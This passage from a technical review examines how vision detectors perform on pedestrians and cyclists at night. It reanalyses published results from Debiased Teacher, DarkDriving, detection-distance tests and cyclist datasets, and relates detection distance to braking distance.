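Debiased Teacher changes the basic method in three ways. It darkens the daytime images and adds artificial noise and lens flare, so that the student's early training images look more like night ones. It also cuts objects out of these altered images and pastes them into real night images, and pastes objects from night images into the altered ones. Finally, it favors rare classes by making the chance of pasting an object proportional to (1 − r)⁴, where r is its class's share of all objects. With cars at 55% and bicycles at 0.6%, roughly their shares in Lin and colleagues' training sets, a bicycle is about 24 times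 as likely to be pasted as a car.

The third change affects how pseudo-labels are selected. Each class has its own confidence threshold, between 0.8 and 0.95. A teacher prediction below the threshold can still become a label if its confidence exceeds 0.5 and the student predicts the same class in nearly the same place, with an IoU above 0.6. This can recover a faint cyclist whom both models detect, but a cyclist whom both miss stays unlabelled. Agreement between the models is also weak evidence, because the teacher is an average of earlier versions of the student.

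### What the night scores show

Cui and colleagues report an mAP of 50.9 on BDD100K's night images for their method, Debiased Teacher. They list 41.1 for a detector trained only on day images and 46.2 for one trained on labelled night images. These averages are not comparable, so they do not establish Debiased Teacher's apparent lead over the detector that learned from human labels. The figures of 41.1 and 46.2 match the class scores only if the sum of nine classes is divided by ten, as if BDD100K's very rare tenth class, trains, had scored zero. The averages for the rival methods that Cui and colleagues reran are divided by nine. The table below divides by nine throughout, which gives Debiased Teacher an average of 51.4, slightly above the published figure.

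| Method | Pedestrian | Rider | Bicycle | Car | Mean of nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-only training | 50.0 | 28.9 | 39.5 | 66.6 | 45.6 |
| 2PCNet | 50.2 | 30.0 | 41.0 | 68.6 | 47.6 |
| CoS | 50.8 | 32.3 | 39.6 | 69.1 | 48.4 |
| ISP-Teacher | 52.5 | 33.2 | 40.1 | 67.7 | 49.2 |
| Debiased Teacher | 52.8 | 35.7 | 46.0 | 63.2 | 51.4 |
| Labelled night training | 52.1 | 35.0 | 41.8 | 73.6 | 51.4 |

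CoS and ISP-Teacher are two other teacher-student methods. On this calculation, Debiased Teacher gains 5.7 points over day-only training, rather than 9.8, and ties with the detector trained on labelled night images. Matching that detector without human-labelled night images would still be useful. On two other datasets, where the averages are consistent, Debiased Teacher beat the night-trained detector by 5.8 and 8.5 points. It could do so because it also learns from labelled daytime images, which the night-trained detector did not.

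Debiased Teacher's gains over ISP-Teacher are uneven across classes. It is only 0.3 points better on pedestrians and is 4.5 points worse on cars. More than half of its lead in the average comes from motorcycles, where it scores 45.7 against ISP-Teacher's 33.7, although motorcycles are far rarer than pedestrians in BDD100K.

Cui and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time. The basic teacher-student detector scored 45.8. Altering the daytime images raised this to 48.9, and pasting in objects with priority for rare classes raised it to 50.3. Pasting without that priority lowered the score from 48.9 to 48.1. Correcting the pseudo-labels, the step aimed most directly at self-reinforcing errors, added the last 0.6 points, the smallest gain on BDD100K. The same step added 1.9 points on TDND, a dataset with heavy rain and snow.

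### Better on average, worse at a distance

The supplement to *Debiased Teacher for Day-to-Night Domain Adaptive Object Detection* splits the BDD100K results by the size of the object in the image. Debiased Teacher leads the other methods by about 3 points on large objects but trails CoS and ISP-Teacher on small ones. The scores combine all classes, so there is no separate score for small pedestrians or small cyclists. But the small group usually includes distant people, whom a car still has time to brake for. Lin and colleagues note that dipped headlights reach about 50 metres, while a car at high speed can need more than 100 metres to stop.

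A new detector can have higher overall recall than an old one and still miss more distant pedestrians. Suppose a night test contains 60 nearby pedestrians and 40 distant ones. The old detector finds 42 of the nearby pedestrians and 16 of the distant ones, an overall recall of 58%. The new detector finds 50 nearby and 12 distant. Overall recall rises to 62%, but recall for distant pedestrians falls from 40% to 30%.

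Cui and colleagues do not explain the weakness on small objects, but the design of their method suggests some reasons. Its thresholds vary by class but not by size, so a distant pedestrian needs the same confidence as a nearby one to become a label. The rule that can keep a less confident prediction requires the teacher's and student's boxes to overlap closely, which is harder for small boxes. Pasting in more bicycles also does not ensure that the student trains on more bicycles at a distance.

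2PCNet addresses size more directly. The teacher labels a night image at full size, and the student trains on a shrunken copy with the same labels. A nearby person the teacher can easily identify becomes a small training example for the student. But the shrunken person may still have clearer edges and better lighting than someone who is far away.

Ordinary day-trained detectors also perform poorly on small objects at night. When Lin and colleagues tested their day-only detector on night images instead of day images, its score averaged over IoU thresholds fell 45% on large objects, from 65.3 to 35.6, and 60% on small ones, from 19.9 to 8.0.

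### What counts as night

All these comparisons depend on the time-of-day label, which describes light only roughly. Lin and colleagues point out that people judge day, night and dusk subjectively. The astronomical definition they cite counts as dawn or dusk any time when the centre of the sun is between 0 and 18 degrees below the horizon, which includes both a bright sky and near darkness. With street lamps, a busy junction at midnight can be brighter than a country road at dusk, and a single night image may show one pedestrian under a lamp and another in deep shadow.

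Researchers have also used the word "night" for different sets of BDD100K images. Cui and colleagues used 27,971 night images for training and 3,929 for testing, a total of 31,900, the same number that Lin and colleagues counted. They note that the original runs of 2PCNet, CoS and ISP-Teacher used 32,998 for training and 4,707 for testing. That is 5,805 more images in total, close to the number that BDD100K labels as dawn or dusk, so the earlier "night" sets probably included dawn and dusk images.

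When Cui and colleagues reran the three methods on the smaller sets, the nine-class averages were 3.9 to 6.5 points lower than in the original reports. Other changes in training may account for some of that drop, but it is about as large as Debiased Teacher's gain over day-only training. The day-only and labelled-night scores in the table match those in 2PCNet class by class, so they appear to come from the older, probably easier test set. Debiased Teacher may therefore compare better with them than it appears to in the table.

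Even night-only test sets can differ widely. In the 2026 study, the standard YOLOv8n scored 51.5 on 525 test images from the authors' hand-picked night collection, but only 38.6 on the much larger night test. This 12.9-point difference is almost three times the 4.4-point difference between the large day and night sets. Measuring the brightness around each person and their contrast with the background would describe the conditions better than one label for the whole image.

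Wrong time-of-day labels usually make the gap between day and night detection look smaller. Suppose a detector finds 80% of objects by day and 60% at night. If 10% of the objects in each slice belong in the other, the measured rates become 78% and 62%, and the measured gap shrinks from 20 points to 16.

Missing boxes can have a larger effect, and poor light makes them more likely. Suppose a set of night images contains 100 people and annotators label 80 of them. The detector finds 60 of those 80, but only 4 of the 20 unlabeled people, who are in the darkest places. Its measured recall is 75%, but its true recall is 64%. If daytime recall is 85% and the daytime labels are complete, the reported gap between day and night is 10 points and the true gap is 21. The four people whom the detector found and the annotators missed count as false alarms, which lowers measured precision.

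An evaluator can estimate the size of this problem by asking a second group of annotators to relabel a sample of night images with the rest of each video available. The video helps because a person who is nearly invisible at the tenth second may walk under a street lamp two seconds later.

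## The same road by day and by night: DarkDriving and measured detection distance

The day and night images in BDD100K come from different videos, so they differ in more than lighting. Traffic is often thinner at night, and different people are on the street. Statistical methods can correct for some of these differences, but photographing the same scene by day and by night is more direct.

Matching day and night images of the same scene is hard from a moving car. Some datasets pair bright and dark images by changing the camera's exposure in a small, static scene. Dark Zurich, a driving dataset, matches day and night images by GPS, but the positions can differ by metres and the traffic has changed. For *DarkDriving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated whole drives on a closed 69-acre test field at Chang'an University in China.

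### Repeating a drive to within five centimetres

A person first drove each route at about 9 mph (14 km/h) while the car recorded its own position and speed. The car then followed that path by itself, once by day and once at night. It found its position by matching lidar scans to a detailed 3D map of the site, because GPS was not reliable enough. The two runs still did not line up frame by frame, partly because the camera took ten images a second by day and only six at night. For each daytime image, software found the nighttime image with the closest camera position and viewing direction, and kept the pair only if the mismatch was within 5 cm.

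This produced 13,811 pairs. Four people then spent five hours each removing pairs that were misaligned by decimetres or that showed a staff member or another vehicle in only one image. They kept 9,538 pairs.

Each day and night pair shows the same road and parked cars from the same viewpoint, so each car is at the same distance in both images, covers the same number of pixels and has the same parts hidden. The light and the camera's exposure differ. Wang and colleagues used 12 lighting arrangements at night, combining street lamps on one side, both sides or neither with different lights on the parked cars.

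The 9,538 pairs come from only 23 pairs of drives, several of them along the same route. If the correlation within each drive were 0.5, as assumed in the earlier examples, the 9,538 pairs would carry about as much information as 46 independent pairs.

### Brightening the image first

Low-light enhancement software brightens a dark image before it is passed to the detector. Aligned pairs help train this software because the daytime image shows what the result should look like. Wang and colleagues tested six enhancement methods on DarkDriving's night images with two copies of YOLOv11, a fast detector. One copy was trained only on COCO, and the other was also trained on DarkDriving's daytime images. The table gives AP for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

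| Image given to the detector | COCO training only | With daytime training on the site |
|---|---|---|
| Original night image | 31.6 | 16.6 |
| CLIP-LIT | 30.9 | 18.3 |
| EnlightenGAN | 29.1 | 9.3 |
| LightTheNight | 22.7 | 14.1 |
| Retinexformer | 17.3 | 21.5 |
| LLFormer | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| SNR-Aware | 36.3 | 55.0 |

Five of the six enhancement methods made the COCO detector worse, so a better-looking image evidently doesn't guarantee better detection. Retinexformer's images were much closer to the real daytime ones than the originals were (a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 23.7 decibels against 6.6), yet AP fell by almost half. Enhancement can smooth away edges or add textures that weren't in the detector's training data.

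SNR-Aware's score of 55.0 is impressive but probably inflated. The researchers split each drive at random into training and test images, so the enhancement software was apparently trained on images showing the same stretches of road and parked cars as the test images, from nearby positions. The overlap may also have inflated its 4.7-point gain with the COCO detector.

The paper gives no daytime AP for the matching images. Its results show which enhancement method works best at night but not how much darkness reduced detection, even though the paired images make that comparison possible.

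For 3D detection, which estimates an object's position and orientation in space, Wang and colleagues used night images from nuScenes, a dataset recorded on public roads. They brightened images from only the front camera, one of six. SNR-Aware raised the AP of BEVDepth, a camera-only detector, from 13.4 to 14.8, and that of CRN, which combines cameras and radar, from 43.5 to 48.1. LightTheNight did better with both, at 17.6 and 48.5. Both detectors had been trained on daytime data. CRN scored about 30 points higher than BEVDepth, a far larger difference than any gain from brightening, but the two also differ in design, so radar may not account for all of it.

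The closed site that makes this control possible also limits what the results cover. The cars in the images are parked, and the camera car moves at a leisurely cycling pace. The annotators labelled only cars, so there are no scores for pedestrians or cyclists. DarkDriving can show how darkness affects the image of a parked car, but a person in dark clothing is smaller, reflects less light and moves.

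### Why dark images are harder

The most basic cause is a shortage of photons. They arrive at random, so a pixel that collects N of them on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. The camera's electronics add their own noise, r. The signal-to-noise ratio of a pixel is roughly

SNR = N / √(N + r²)

Suppose a pixel collects 10,000 photons from the road by day and 100 at night, and r is 5. The SNR falls from 100 to 9. If a cyclist's jacket is 20% darker than the road behind it, the difference between them is 20 times the noise by day and less than twice the noise at night. Brightening the image does not help, because it multiplies the difference and the noise by the same factor. Software can also average neighbouring pixels, which works well for a large object but poorly for a distant cyclist who covers only a few pixels.

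A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. The DarkDriving camera ran more slowly at night to allow longer exposures, and the low driving speed was partly meant to avoid blur. In a similar camera, with 2,448 pixels across a 41-degree view, the image of a cyclist crossing 30 metres ahead at 15 km/h would move about 2 pixels during a 5-millisecond exposure and 14 pixels during a 30-millisecond one. At that distance, 14 pixels is about the width of the rider's lower leg.

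Night scenes also contain extreme contrasts. A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light it can record in one exposure. Haensel and Bertram (2026), in *From Light Pulses to Selective Enhancement*, measured the light from two test dummies 30 metres away in the headlights. The reflective strip on the cyclist's tyre was 24 times as bright as the pedestrian's clothing. An oncoming headlight is far brighter still. An exposure long enough to show the clothing turns the area around the headlight white, but shortening it enough to capture the headlight leaves the clothing black.

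Finally, on an unlit road the car has to supply its own light. The light that reaches a person falls with the square of the distance, and so does the number of pixels the person covers. The camera therefore receives one-sixteenth as much light from a person at 100 metres as from the same person at 50. Dipped headlights make this worse because their beam has a sharp upper edge to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers, so they light the road, bicycle wheels and a pedestrian's legs much better than a torso or head.

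### How far away detection becomes unreliable

Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD), the measure that Jiang and colleagues proposed for unstable detections on the highway, expresses these effects in metres. They score each image by multiplying the detector's confidence by the IoU of its box. At distance x this score, Y(x), varies between images. PCD is the greatest distance at which the score is still likely enough to be good enough:

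PCD = max{x : P(Y(x) > y*) > p*}

The user chooses y*, the lowest acceptable score, and p*, the required probability of exceeding it. To estimate that probability, Jiang and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the average score, measure the spread of scores around it in different parts of the distance range, and assume the scores are normally distributed. If the average at 40 metres is 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance of exceeding a y* of 0.5 is 69%. That distance passes if p* is 0.5 and fails if p* is 0.7.

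Because the formula takes the maximum, it can still return 50 metres for a detector that fails between 30 and 40 metres but recovers at 50. For braking, the distance at which detection first becomes unreliable also matters.

The average PCD, or aPCD, summarizes the results over many combinations of the two thresholds. Jiang and colleagues calculated it for five general-purpose detectors, using images of a red car and a pedestrian dummy at distances from 4 to 250 metres. They recorded the images on the Virginia Smart Roads, a test track with towers that produce artificial rain. The table gives aPCD in metres for the pedestrian.

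| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, street lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 25.3 | 18.7 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Grounding DINO | 22.4 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 10.2 |
| DyHead | 22.4 | 20.8 | 10.1 | 5.5 |
| YOLOX | 13.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| GLIP | 27.4 | 34.5 | 24.2 | 13.6 |
| Mean | 22.2 | 18.9 | 11.8 | 7.3 |

Every night test took place in rain, so comparing a clear day with a rainy night would mix the effects of darkness and rain. *The Impact of Rain on Image Quality from Sensors* reports that heavy artificial rain alone can reduce contrast by up to 70% at 30 metres. Comparing the rainy day with the rainy night is fairer. Between those two conditions, the mean detection distance falls by 38% for the pedestrian and by 62% for the car (from 61 metres to 23). How much detection distance falls on a dry night remains unknown.

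Street lamps increased the mean detection distance for the car to 29 metres but reduced it for the pedestrian, with all five detectors. The paper does not explain this. The lamps may have lit the wet road behind the dummy and reduced the dummy's contrast, or the result may be specific to that dummy and location. The dummy wore a plastic poncho to keep it dry, which gave it a visible halo. A pedestrian in an ordinary dark coat might have been detected at a shorter distance in all four conditions.

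GLIP's detection distance was longer on the rainy day than on the clear one, which is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from single figures. The pedestrian was also farther away on average in the rainy-day images, at 153 metres compared with 108 on the clear day.

### Lidar, radar and event cameras

Radar, like lidar, sends out its own signal, and in Tempe both detected Herzberg several seconds before she became visible in the camera recording. The Virginia dataset includes lidar and radar data, but Jiang and colleagues scored only camera models, so there is no aPCD for the other sensors to compare with the figures above.

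Cowan and Stowe (2024), in *Investigation of ADAS/ADS Sensor and System Response to Rainfall Rate*, compared the sensors on the same track, but varied rainfall rather than light. At 40 mm of rain an hour, two ordinary cameras lost at least 60% of their detection range. The lidars lost about 1% for each millimetre an hour, or roughly 40%, and the radars lost about 20% of their range for a car. Radar range fell more for the dummy, probably because a person returns a weaker signal. The software seems to matter about as much as the sensor, since a camera with its own driver-assistance software lost only 20%, although it could detect only the car.

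Lidar can also fail on the same objects as a camera. In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, Zendel, Huemer and colleagues list 136 lidar hazards, each linked to a related camera hazard. Very bright light can saturate both sensors, and a matte black surface can reflect too little laser light for lidar to detect. They then searched a daytime driving dataset for images showing such camera hazards and checked the lidar data from the same moment. Of 94 images with dark, underexposed objects, 52 also had degraded lidar data, though only 14 severely. Many of the objects were moving cars, for which the cause was hard to establish.

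The overlap between two sensors' failures matters when an engineer estimates what the second sensor adds. If a camera misses 30% of pedestrians at night and a lidar misses 10%, the two together will miss 3% if their failures are independent. If the lidar misses only people whom the camera also misses, the two together will miss 10%.

Each pixel in an event camera reports only changes in brightness, within microseconds, and the sensor's dynamic range exceeds 120 decibels, or a million to one. Haensel and Bertram mounted one near the headlights of a test car and drove at 30 and 50 km/h towards pedestrian and cyclist dummies crossing the road at night. They turned each 10 milliseconds of pixel reports into an image and passed the images to a detector trained on other event-camera data.

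With steady headlights and no street lamps, AP for the cyclist was between 69 and 79, depending on speed and beam. With street lamps, it was between 48 and 63. At 30 km/h on dipped beam, the pedestrian's AP fell from about 50 to 32 with street lamps on. Haensel and Bertram attribute this to extra noise across the sensor, so the explanation may not apply to the ordinary cameras in Virginia. Still, both tests give reason to doubt that detection is always easier on a lit street.

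The researchers also pulsed the headlights, because each flicker changes a lit object's brightness and triggers more reports. At 976 pulses a second on high beam, without street lamps, the cyclist's AP reached 87.2 at 50 km/h. At 200 pulses a second, a rate common in production cars, one dipped-beam setting reduced the cyclist's AP from 69.2 to 12.8 and the pedestrian's to 1.1. Only 3 of the 32 combinations they tried improved detection of both dummies.

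In these tests the cyclist was usually easier to detect than the pedestrian, mainly because the bicycle had reflectors that met the regulations. Herzberg's bicycle had no side reflectors. The results also do not show that event cameras outperform ordinary ones at night, because Haensel and Bertram used their car's ordinary camera only to label the images.

### From detection distance to stopping distance

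A detection is useful for stopping only if enough road remains. The distance a car needs is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t the time between detection and full braking, and a the deceleration. Take a car at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with automatic braking that responds in half a second. If the brakes achieve 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, the car travels 6.9 metres before braking and 19.3 metres while braking, a total of 26 metres. On a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 21 metres. If the system only warns a driver, who takes 1.5 seconds to react, the wet distance grows to 40 metres.

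The braking rates are assumptions, and the wet-road rate is fairly generous. The stopping distance that Vassilev and colleagues give for wet asphalt implies a rate of only about 2.4 metres per second squared, which would increase the 26 metres to nearly 50.

If detection happens at a shorter distance D, the car is still moving when it reaches the pedestrian. If D is greater than vt, the car's speed on impact is √(v² − 2a(D − vt)). Otherwise, the car has not begun to brake and hits the pedestrian at its full speed v. The table applies this to the pedestrian distances from Virginia for a car at 50 km/h, using the dry braking rate for the clear day and the wet rate for the other conditions.

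| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, street lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | stops | 31 km/h | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Grounding DINO | stops | 42 km/h | 40 km/h | 46 km/h |
| DyHead | stops | 26 km/h | 46 km/h | 50 km/h |
| YOLOX | 36 km/h | 49 km/h | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |
| GLIP | stops | stops | 16 km/h | 41 km/h |

Four of the five detectors allow the car to stop on the clear day, and none does on the rainy night. GLIP's detection distance is only 10 metres shorter on the rainy night than on the rainy day, but the car stops completely during the day and collides at night.

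These speeds illustrate the calculation and do not predict any real car's performance. The detectors are general models that were not trained for this track, and a car would combine them with a tracker and usually radar. aPCD also averages over strict and lenient thresholds, whereas a braking system would use one setting.

A high detection score for nearby pedestrians can be of little use if the car is too close to stop in time. On the rainy night, Grounding DINO and GLIP each had an AP of 88 for pedestrians who appeared large in the image. Judging from the scores, only about 17 of the 352 images fell into this group. Since the images are spread fairly evenly over the distance range, these pedestrians were probably within about 16 metres, and a car travelling at 50 km/h on a wet road needs 26 metres to stop.

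The choice of confidence threshold can matter as much as the choice of detector. On the same night, GLIP had an AP of 93 for medium-sized pedestrians, who by the same reasoning were roughly 16 to 45 metres away. Its most confident box was usually in the right place, but often had a low score. A car that acted on those low-scoring detections at 45 metres could stop from 65 km/h, but it might also brake for shadows and signposts, which ATG tried to avoid with its one-second delay. Jiang and colleagues recommend low thresholds for emergency braking, but they kept only the most confident box in each image and did not measure false alarms, so their results do not show how often such a car would brake unnecessarily.

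## Cyclists in driving datasets: rare, thin and labelled in different ways

Neither DarkDriving nor the Virginia images have labelled cyclists, so researchers study cyclist detection with larger datasets recorded from vehicles in ordinary traffic. The detectors they test are again research models that do not control a car. The datasets define cyclists differently, which makes detection scores hard to compare across them.

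### What counts as a cyclist

| Dataset | Person riding a bicycle | Parked bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | One "cyclist" box around rider and bicycle | No class |
| Tsinghua-Daimler | One "cyclist" box around rider and bicycle | No class |
| Waymo Open Dataset | One "cyclist" box around rider and bicycle | No class |
| nuScenes | One "bicycle" box around rider and bicycle | "Bicycle", unless it stands in a rack |
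| BDD100K | A "rider" box and a "bike" box | "Bike" |
| EuroCity Persons | A rider box and a vehicle box | Vehicle box, or one group box for several together |

Two older datasets, KITTI from Karlsruhe and Tsinghua-Daimler from Beijing, were recorded entirely by day. The Waymo Open Dataset comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) describes images from 31 European cities, some taken at night. The dataset's "riders" include people on motorbikes, scooters and tricycles, and BDD100K's include motorcyclists.

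KITTI's cyclist AP measures how well a detector finds people on bicycles. The nuScenes bicycle score also covers bicycles without riders, which rarely move into a car's path. If 700 of 1,000 labelled bicycles are parked, and a detector finds 80% of those but only half of the ridden ones, its recall for the class is 71%. BDD100K has no cyclist score, and a detector can do well on its bicycle class while missing the riders.

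Whether a box includes the bicycle or only the rider also affects detection scores. Seen from the side, a cyclist and bicycle might fill a box 1.7 metres long and 1.8 metres high, while the rider's body alone fills one of about 0.8 by 1.5 metres, giving an IoU of 0.39. A detector that drew perfect boxes around riders alone would therefore be scored as missing every such cyclist in a KITTI-style test with a threshold of 0.5. From behind, both boxes are about 0.6 metres wide and the IoU is 0.83, so the mismatch mainly affects cyclists crossing the road.

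Braun and colleagues trained a detector with each kind of box. They took the geometric mean of its miss rates at nine settings, which allowed between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image. With boxes around the rider alone, the miss rate by day was 8.8% for riders and 9.3% for pedestrians. Riders appeared harder to detect than pedestrians when the boxes included the vehicle, with miss rates of 11.1% and 9.4%.

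Other datasets label cyclists differently. In *InfraParis* (2023), "rider" means only the human, and riderless bicycles share a class with riderless motorbikes. *D²-City* (2019), a set of dashcam videos from China, labels the rider as a person, draws a separate box around the bicycle and gives both the same group number. This seems the most useful of these arrangements, because an evaluator can join the two boxes or keep them apart, depending on the test.

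### How rare cyclists are

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians per frame across about 40,000 labelled frames. The dataset includes only classes with at least 10,000 boxes. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues, 2026) puts cyclists at less than 1% of the dataset's 1.4 million boxes, so nuScenes must have between 10,000 and 14,000 bicycle boxes.

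The BDD100K row below comes from *Multi-Modal Camera-Based Detection of Vulnerable Road Users* (2025), in which Brown, Berrio Perez and colleagues merged BDD100K's training images with smaller sets from KITTI and Teledyne FLIR. BDD100K supplies about 80% of the combined images.

| Dataset | Cars or vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists, riders or bicycles | Pedestrians per cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
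| KITTI | – | about 9,400 | about 3,300 | 3 |
| Tsinghua-Daimler | – | 8,919 | 23,442 | 0.4 |
| nuScenes | about 800,000 | about 280,000 | 10,000–14,000 | 20–28 |
| BDD100K, merged | 817,058 | 129,825 | 16,414 | 8 |
| EuroCity Persons, day | – | 183,182 | 18,216 | 10 |
| EuroCity Persons, night | – | 35,323 | 1,564 | 23 |

The KITTI, Tsinghua-Daimler and EuroCity figures come from Braun and colleagues, who count only people. *Objective Bicycle Occlusion Level Classification using a Deformable Parts-Based Model* (Mangubat and Gilroy, 2025) gives 22,161 cyclists for Tsinghua-Daimler. The other 1,281 people in Braun and colleagues' count may be riders of other vehicles. The Waymo Open Dataset has about 12 million 3D boxes in four classes, but Caesar and colleagues' comparison does not give a figure for each class.

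The Tsinghua-Daimler dataset has more riders than pedestrians because its makers set out to record cyclists in Beijing. In other datasets, cyclists are rare partly because of where and when the cars drove.

### Scores by class

The table gives AP for several detectors. The nuScenes rows are from 2019 and serve as history.

| Detector and test data | Sensor | Matching rule | Car or vehicle | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
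|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, nuScenes (2019) | Lidar | Centre distance | 68.4 | 59.7 | 1.1 (bicycle) |
| MonoDIS, nuScenes (2019) | Camera | Centre distance | 47.8 | 37.0 | 24.5 (bicycle) |
| Debiased Teacher, BDD100K at night (2025) | Camera | IoU above 0.5 | 63.2 | 52.8 | 35.7 (rider), 46.0 (bicycle) |
| VoxelNeXt, Munich, before adaptation (2026) | Lidar | Centre distance | 79.3 | 51.8 | 59.5 |
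| VoxelNeXt, Munich, after adaptation (2026) | Lidar | Centre distance | 83.5 | 70.5 | 77.7 |

Under the centre-distance rule, a prediction matches a label if the distance between their centres on the ground is within a set limit. nuScenes averages AP over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Caesar and colleagues chose this rule because, for a thin object, a small position error can leave no overlap between the predicted and labelled boxes. If a bicycle is 0.6 metres wide and the detector places it 0.6 metres too far to one side, the IoU is zero.

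The matching rule also affects which sensor looks better. With IoU matching, the camera detectors' AP for bicycles stayed at zero. With a distance limit of 2 metres, the camera detector MonoDIS beat both lidar detectors. But the 4-metre limit, about the width of a traffic lane, is very lenient for a cyclist.

MonoDIS was trained on rare classes more often than PointPillars was, so PointPillars' score of 1.1 does not show that lidar cannot detect bicycles. In 2026, four lidar detectors trained on nuScenes scored between 47.0 and 59.5 on cyclists in Munich before any adaptation, although that test used denser lidar.

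Finkbeiner and colleagues recorded the Munich data from a bicycle. They trained the detectors further on 941 automatically labelled frames, after which VoxelNeXt's cyclist score was within 6 points of its vehicle score. All four detectors did worse on pedestrians than on cyclists, before and after this training. Finkbeiner and colleagues attribute this to the sensor's low position, which makes poles and plants look more like standing people.

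The test set has only 365 cyclist boxes, in 86 frames from three 15-second scenes. If every cyclist had stayed in view for a whole scene, those boxes would show about 13 people. There were probably more, but the score is still based on very little independent evidence.

Some other camera results show a larger gap, but its size varies between datasets. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PAVE*, trained a YOLO detector on images from production cars with driver assistance. At an IoU threshold of 0.75, it scored 41.8 on cars and 27.2 on motorcycles. They report that bicycles were also among the weaker classes. On BDD100K at night, riders score 17 points below pedestrians, while on EuroCity Persons by day the gap is small or absent.

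### Why detectors miss cyclists

The usual explanation for poor cyclist detection is that cyclists are rare in training data. In early 2017, Fairley's *The Self-Driving Car's Bicycle Problem* reported that a leading camera method found 89% of cars but 74% of bicycles on a standard benchmark, and that most training images showed cars. But on EuroCity Persons, detectors did about as well on riders as on pedestrians with a tenth as many training examples, whereas the Munich training set had half as many cyclists as pedestrians. The absolute number of examples may matter more than the ratio. The daytime EuroCity training set contains roughly 11,000 riders, which may be enough to cover most of the ways they look.

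Missing labels make the shortage worse. The labelling software behind the Munich data builds on a tool that discarded cyclists, and even the corrected version missed them more often than it missed other road users. In a test on pedestrian detection, Braun and colleagues found that deleting a quarter of the training boxes at random raised the miss rate from 9.4% to 11.7%, while training on three-quarters of the data raised it only to 10.0%. Leaving people unlabelled does more harm than leaving them out of the data because the detector may learn to treat them as background.

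Lidar also records few points on a distant cyclist. The nuScenes lidar has 32 beams spread over 40 degrees. If the spacing is even, neighbouring beams are about 0.7 metres apart at 30 metres, so two or three of them hit a cyclist 1.8 metres tall. At 50 metres, only one or two do. Cars return more points at every distance because they are larger and more reflective. The nuScenes annotators labelled an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it, so the test can leave out the cyclists that are hardest to detect.

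Much of the area inside a bicycle's outline is empty. Mangubat and Gilroy estimate the total area of a bicycle at 8,364 square centimetres, of which the two wheels, at 3,400 each, make up about four-fifths. They count each wheel as a solid disc, but with a tyre 4 centimetres wide, nearly four-fifths of that disc is spokes and open space, so many laser beams and camera pixels pick up the background behind it. Caesar and colleagues attribute PointPillars' low bicycle score to thin frames and few lidar returns, but they did not test these causes separately.

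The evidence on occlusion, where something blocks part of the view, is less direct. Li and colleagues attribute their low motorcycle and bicycle scores to distance and partial occlusion. Mangubat and Gilroy report that the best methods on Tsinghua-Daimler reached an AP of about 89 in easy cases and lower in harder ones. On EuroCity Persons, one detector's miss rate for pedestrians rose from 8.1% to 33.9% when something hid 40% to 80% of the body. Occlusion probably affects cyclist detection similarly, but datasets define occlusion differently, and Mangubat and Gilroy note that annotators judge it by eye.

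Bicycles also vary more in appearance than cars because they come in many shapes and people hang things on them, Nuno Vasconcelos of the University of California, San Diego, told Fairley. A bicycle's outline also changes with direction, from about 1.7 metres wide when seen from the side to 0.6 metres from behind. The method that found 74% of bicycles scored 59% for their orientation, compared with 88% for cars. Direction is therefore harder to estimate for a bicycle, but these scores don't measure how many cyclists a detector misses because of their pose.

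Braun and colleagues measured confusion between riders and pedestrians. When a detection had to have the correct class to count, the miss rate for riders rose from 8.8% to 10.8%. The miss rate of a detector trained only on pedestrians rose from 9.4% to 11.0% when its boxes around riders counted as false alarms. Training it on riders as a separate class lowered this to 10.3%. Such confusion can mislead a car's path prediction, as it did in Tempe.

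### Training with 580 cyclists and 31,263 cars

Brown and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance in their merged data. They trained YOLOv8m, a medium-sized detector, on 4,000 ordinary camera images labelled with seven classes. The labels included 31,263 cars, 4,880 pedestrians and 580 cyclists. When they removed cars, trucks and buses from the labels, mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell from 51.7 to 27.3.

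They attribute the drop to a shortage of training examples, but there were 580 cyclists in both cases, and the number of pedestrians did not change either. The two averages also cover different classes. If both detectors averaged 27.3 on pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles (leaving out scooters because the validation images contained none), the seven-class detector would need to average 76 on cars, trucks and buses to reach 51.7 overall. An average of 76 is fairly high for a training set with only 515 buses, so removing the vehicle labels may have done some harm. Without separate scores for cyclists, we cannot tell how much.

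A third detector, trained with all classes, had an mAP of 48.1. All four of its published scores match those from an earlier 500-image experiment in the same paper, so it may have had an eighth as much training data as the seven-class detector.

Brown and colleagues then changed the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, so that mistakes on rare classes counted for more. In simplified form,

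L = Σ w(c) × ℓ

where ℓ is the error on one object and w(c) is the weight of its class. If the weights are inversely proportional to the number of examples, one cyclist counts as much as 54 cars. This makes the detector pay more attention to the same 580 cyclists, but it adds no new clothing, poses or lighting.

With the paper's weighted loss, recall rises from 46.2% to 48.0% and mAP from 51.7 to 53.1. The results table appears to show recall rising from 30.0%, because the four baseline scores are in different columns from those in the previous table. The 1.4-point gain in mAP could easily be noise, since the validation set has 156 cyclists and only 33 motorcycles, and motorcycles count as much as cars in the average.

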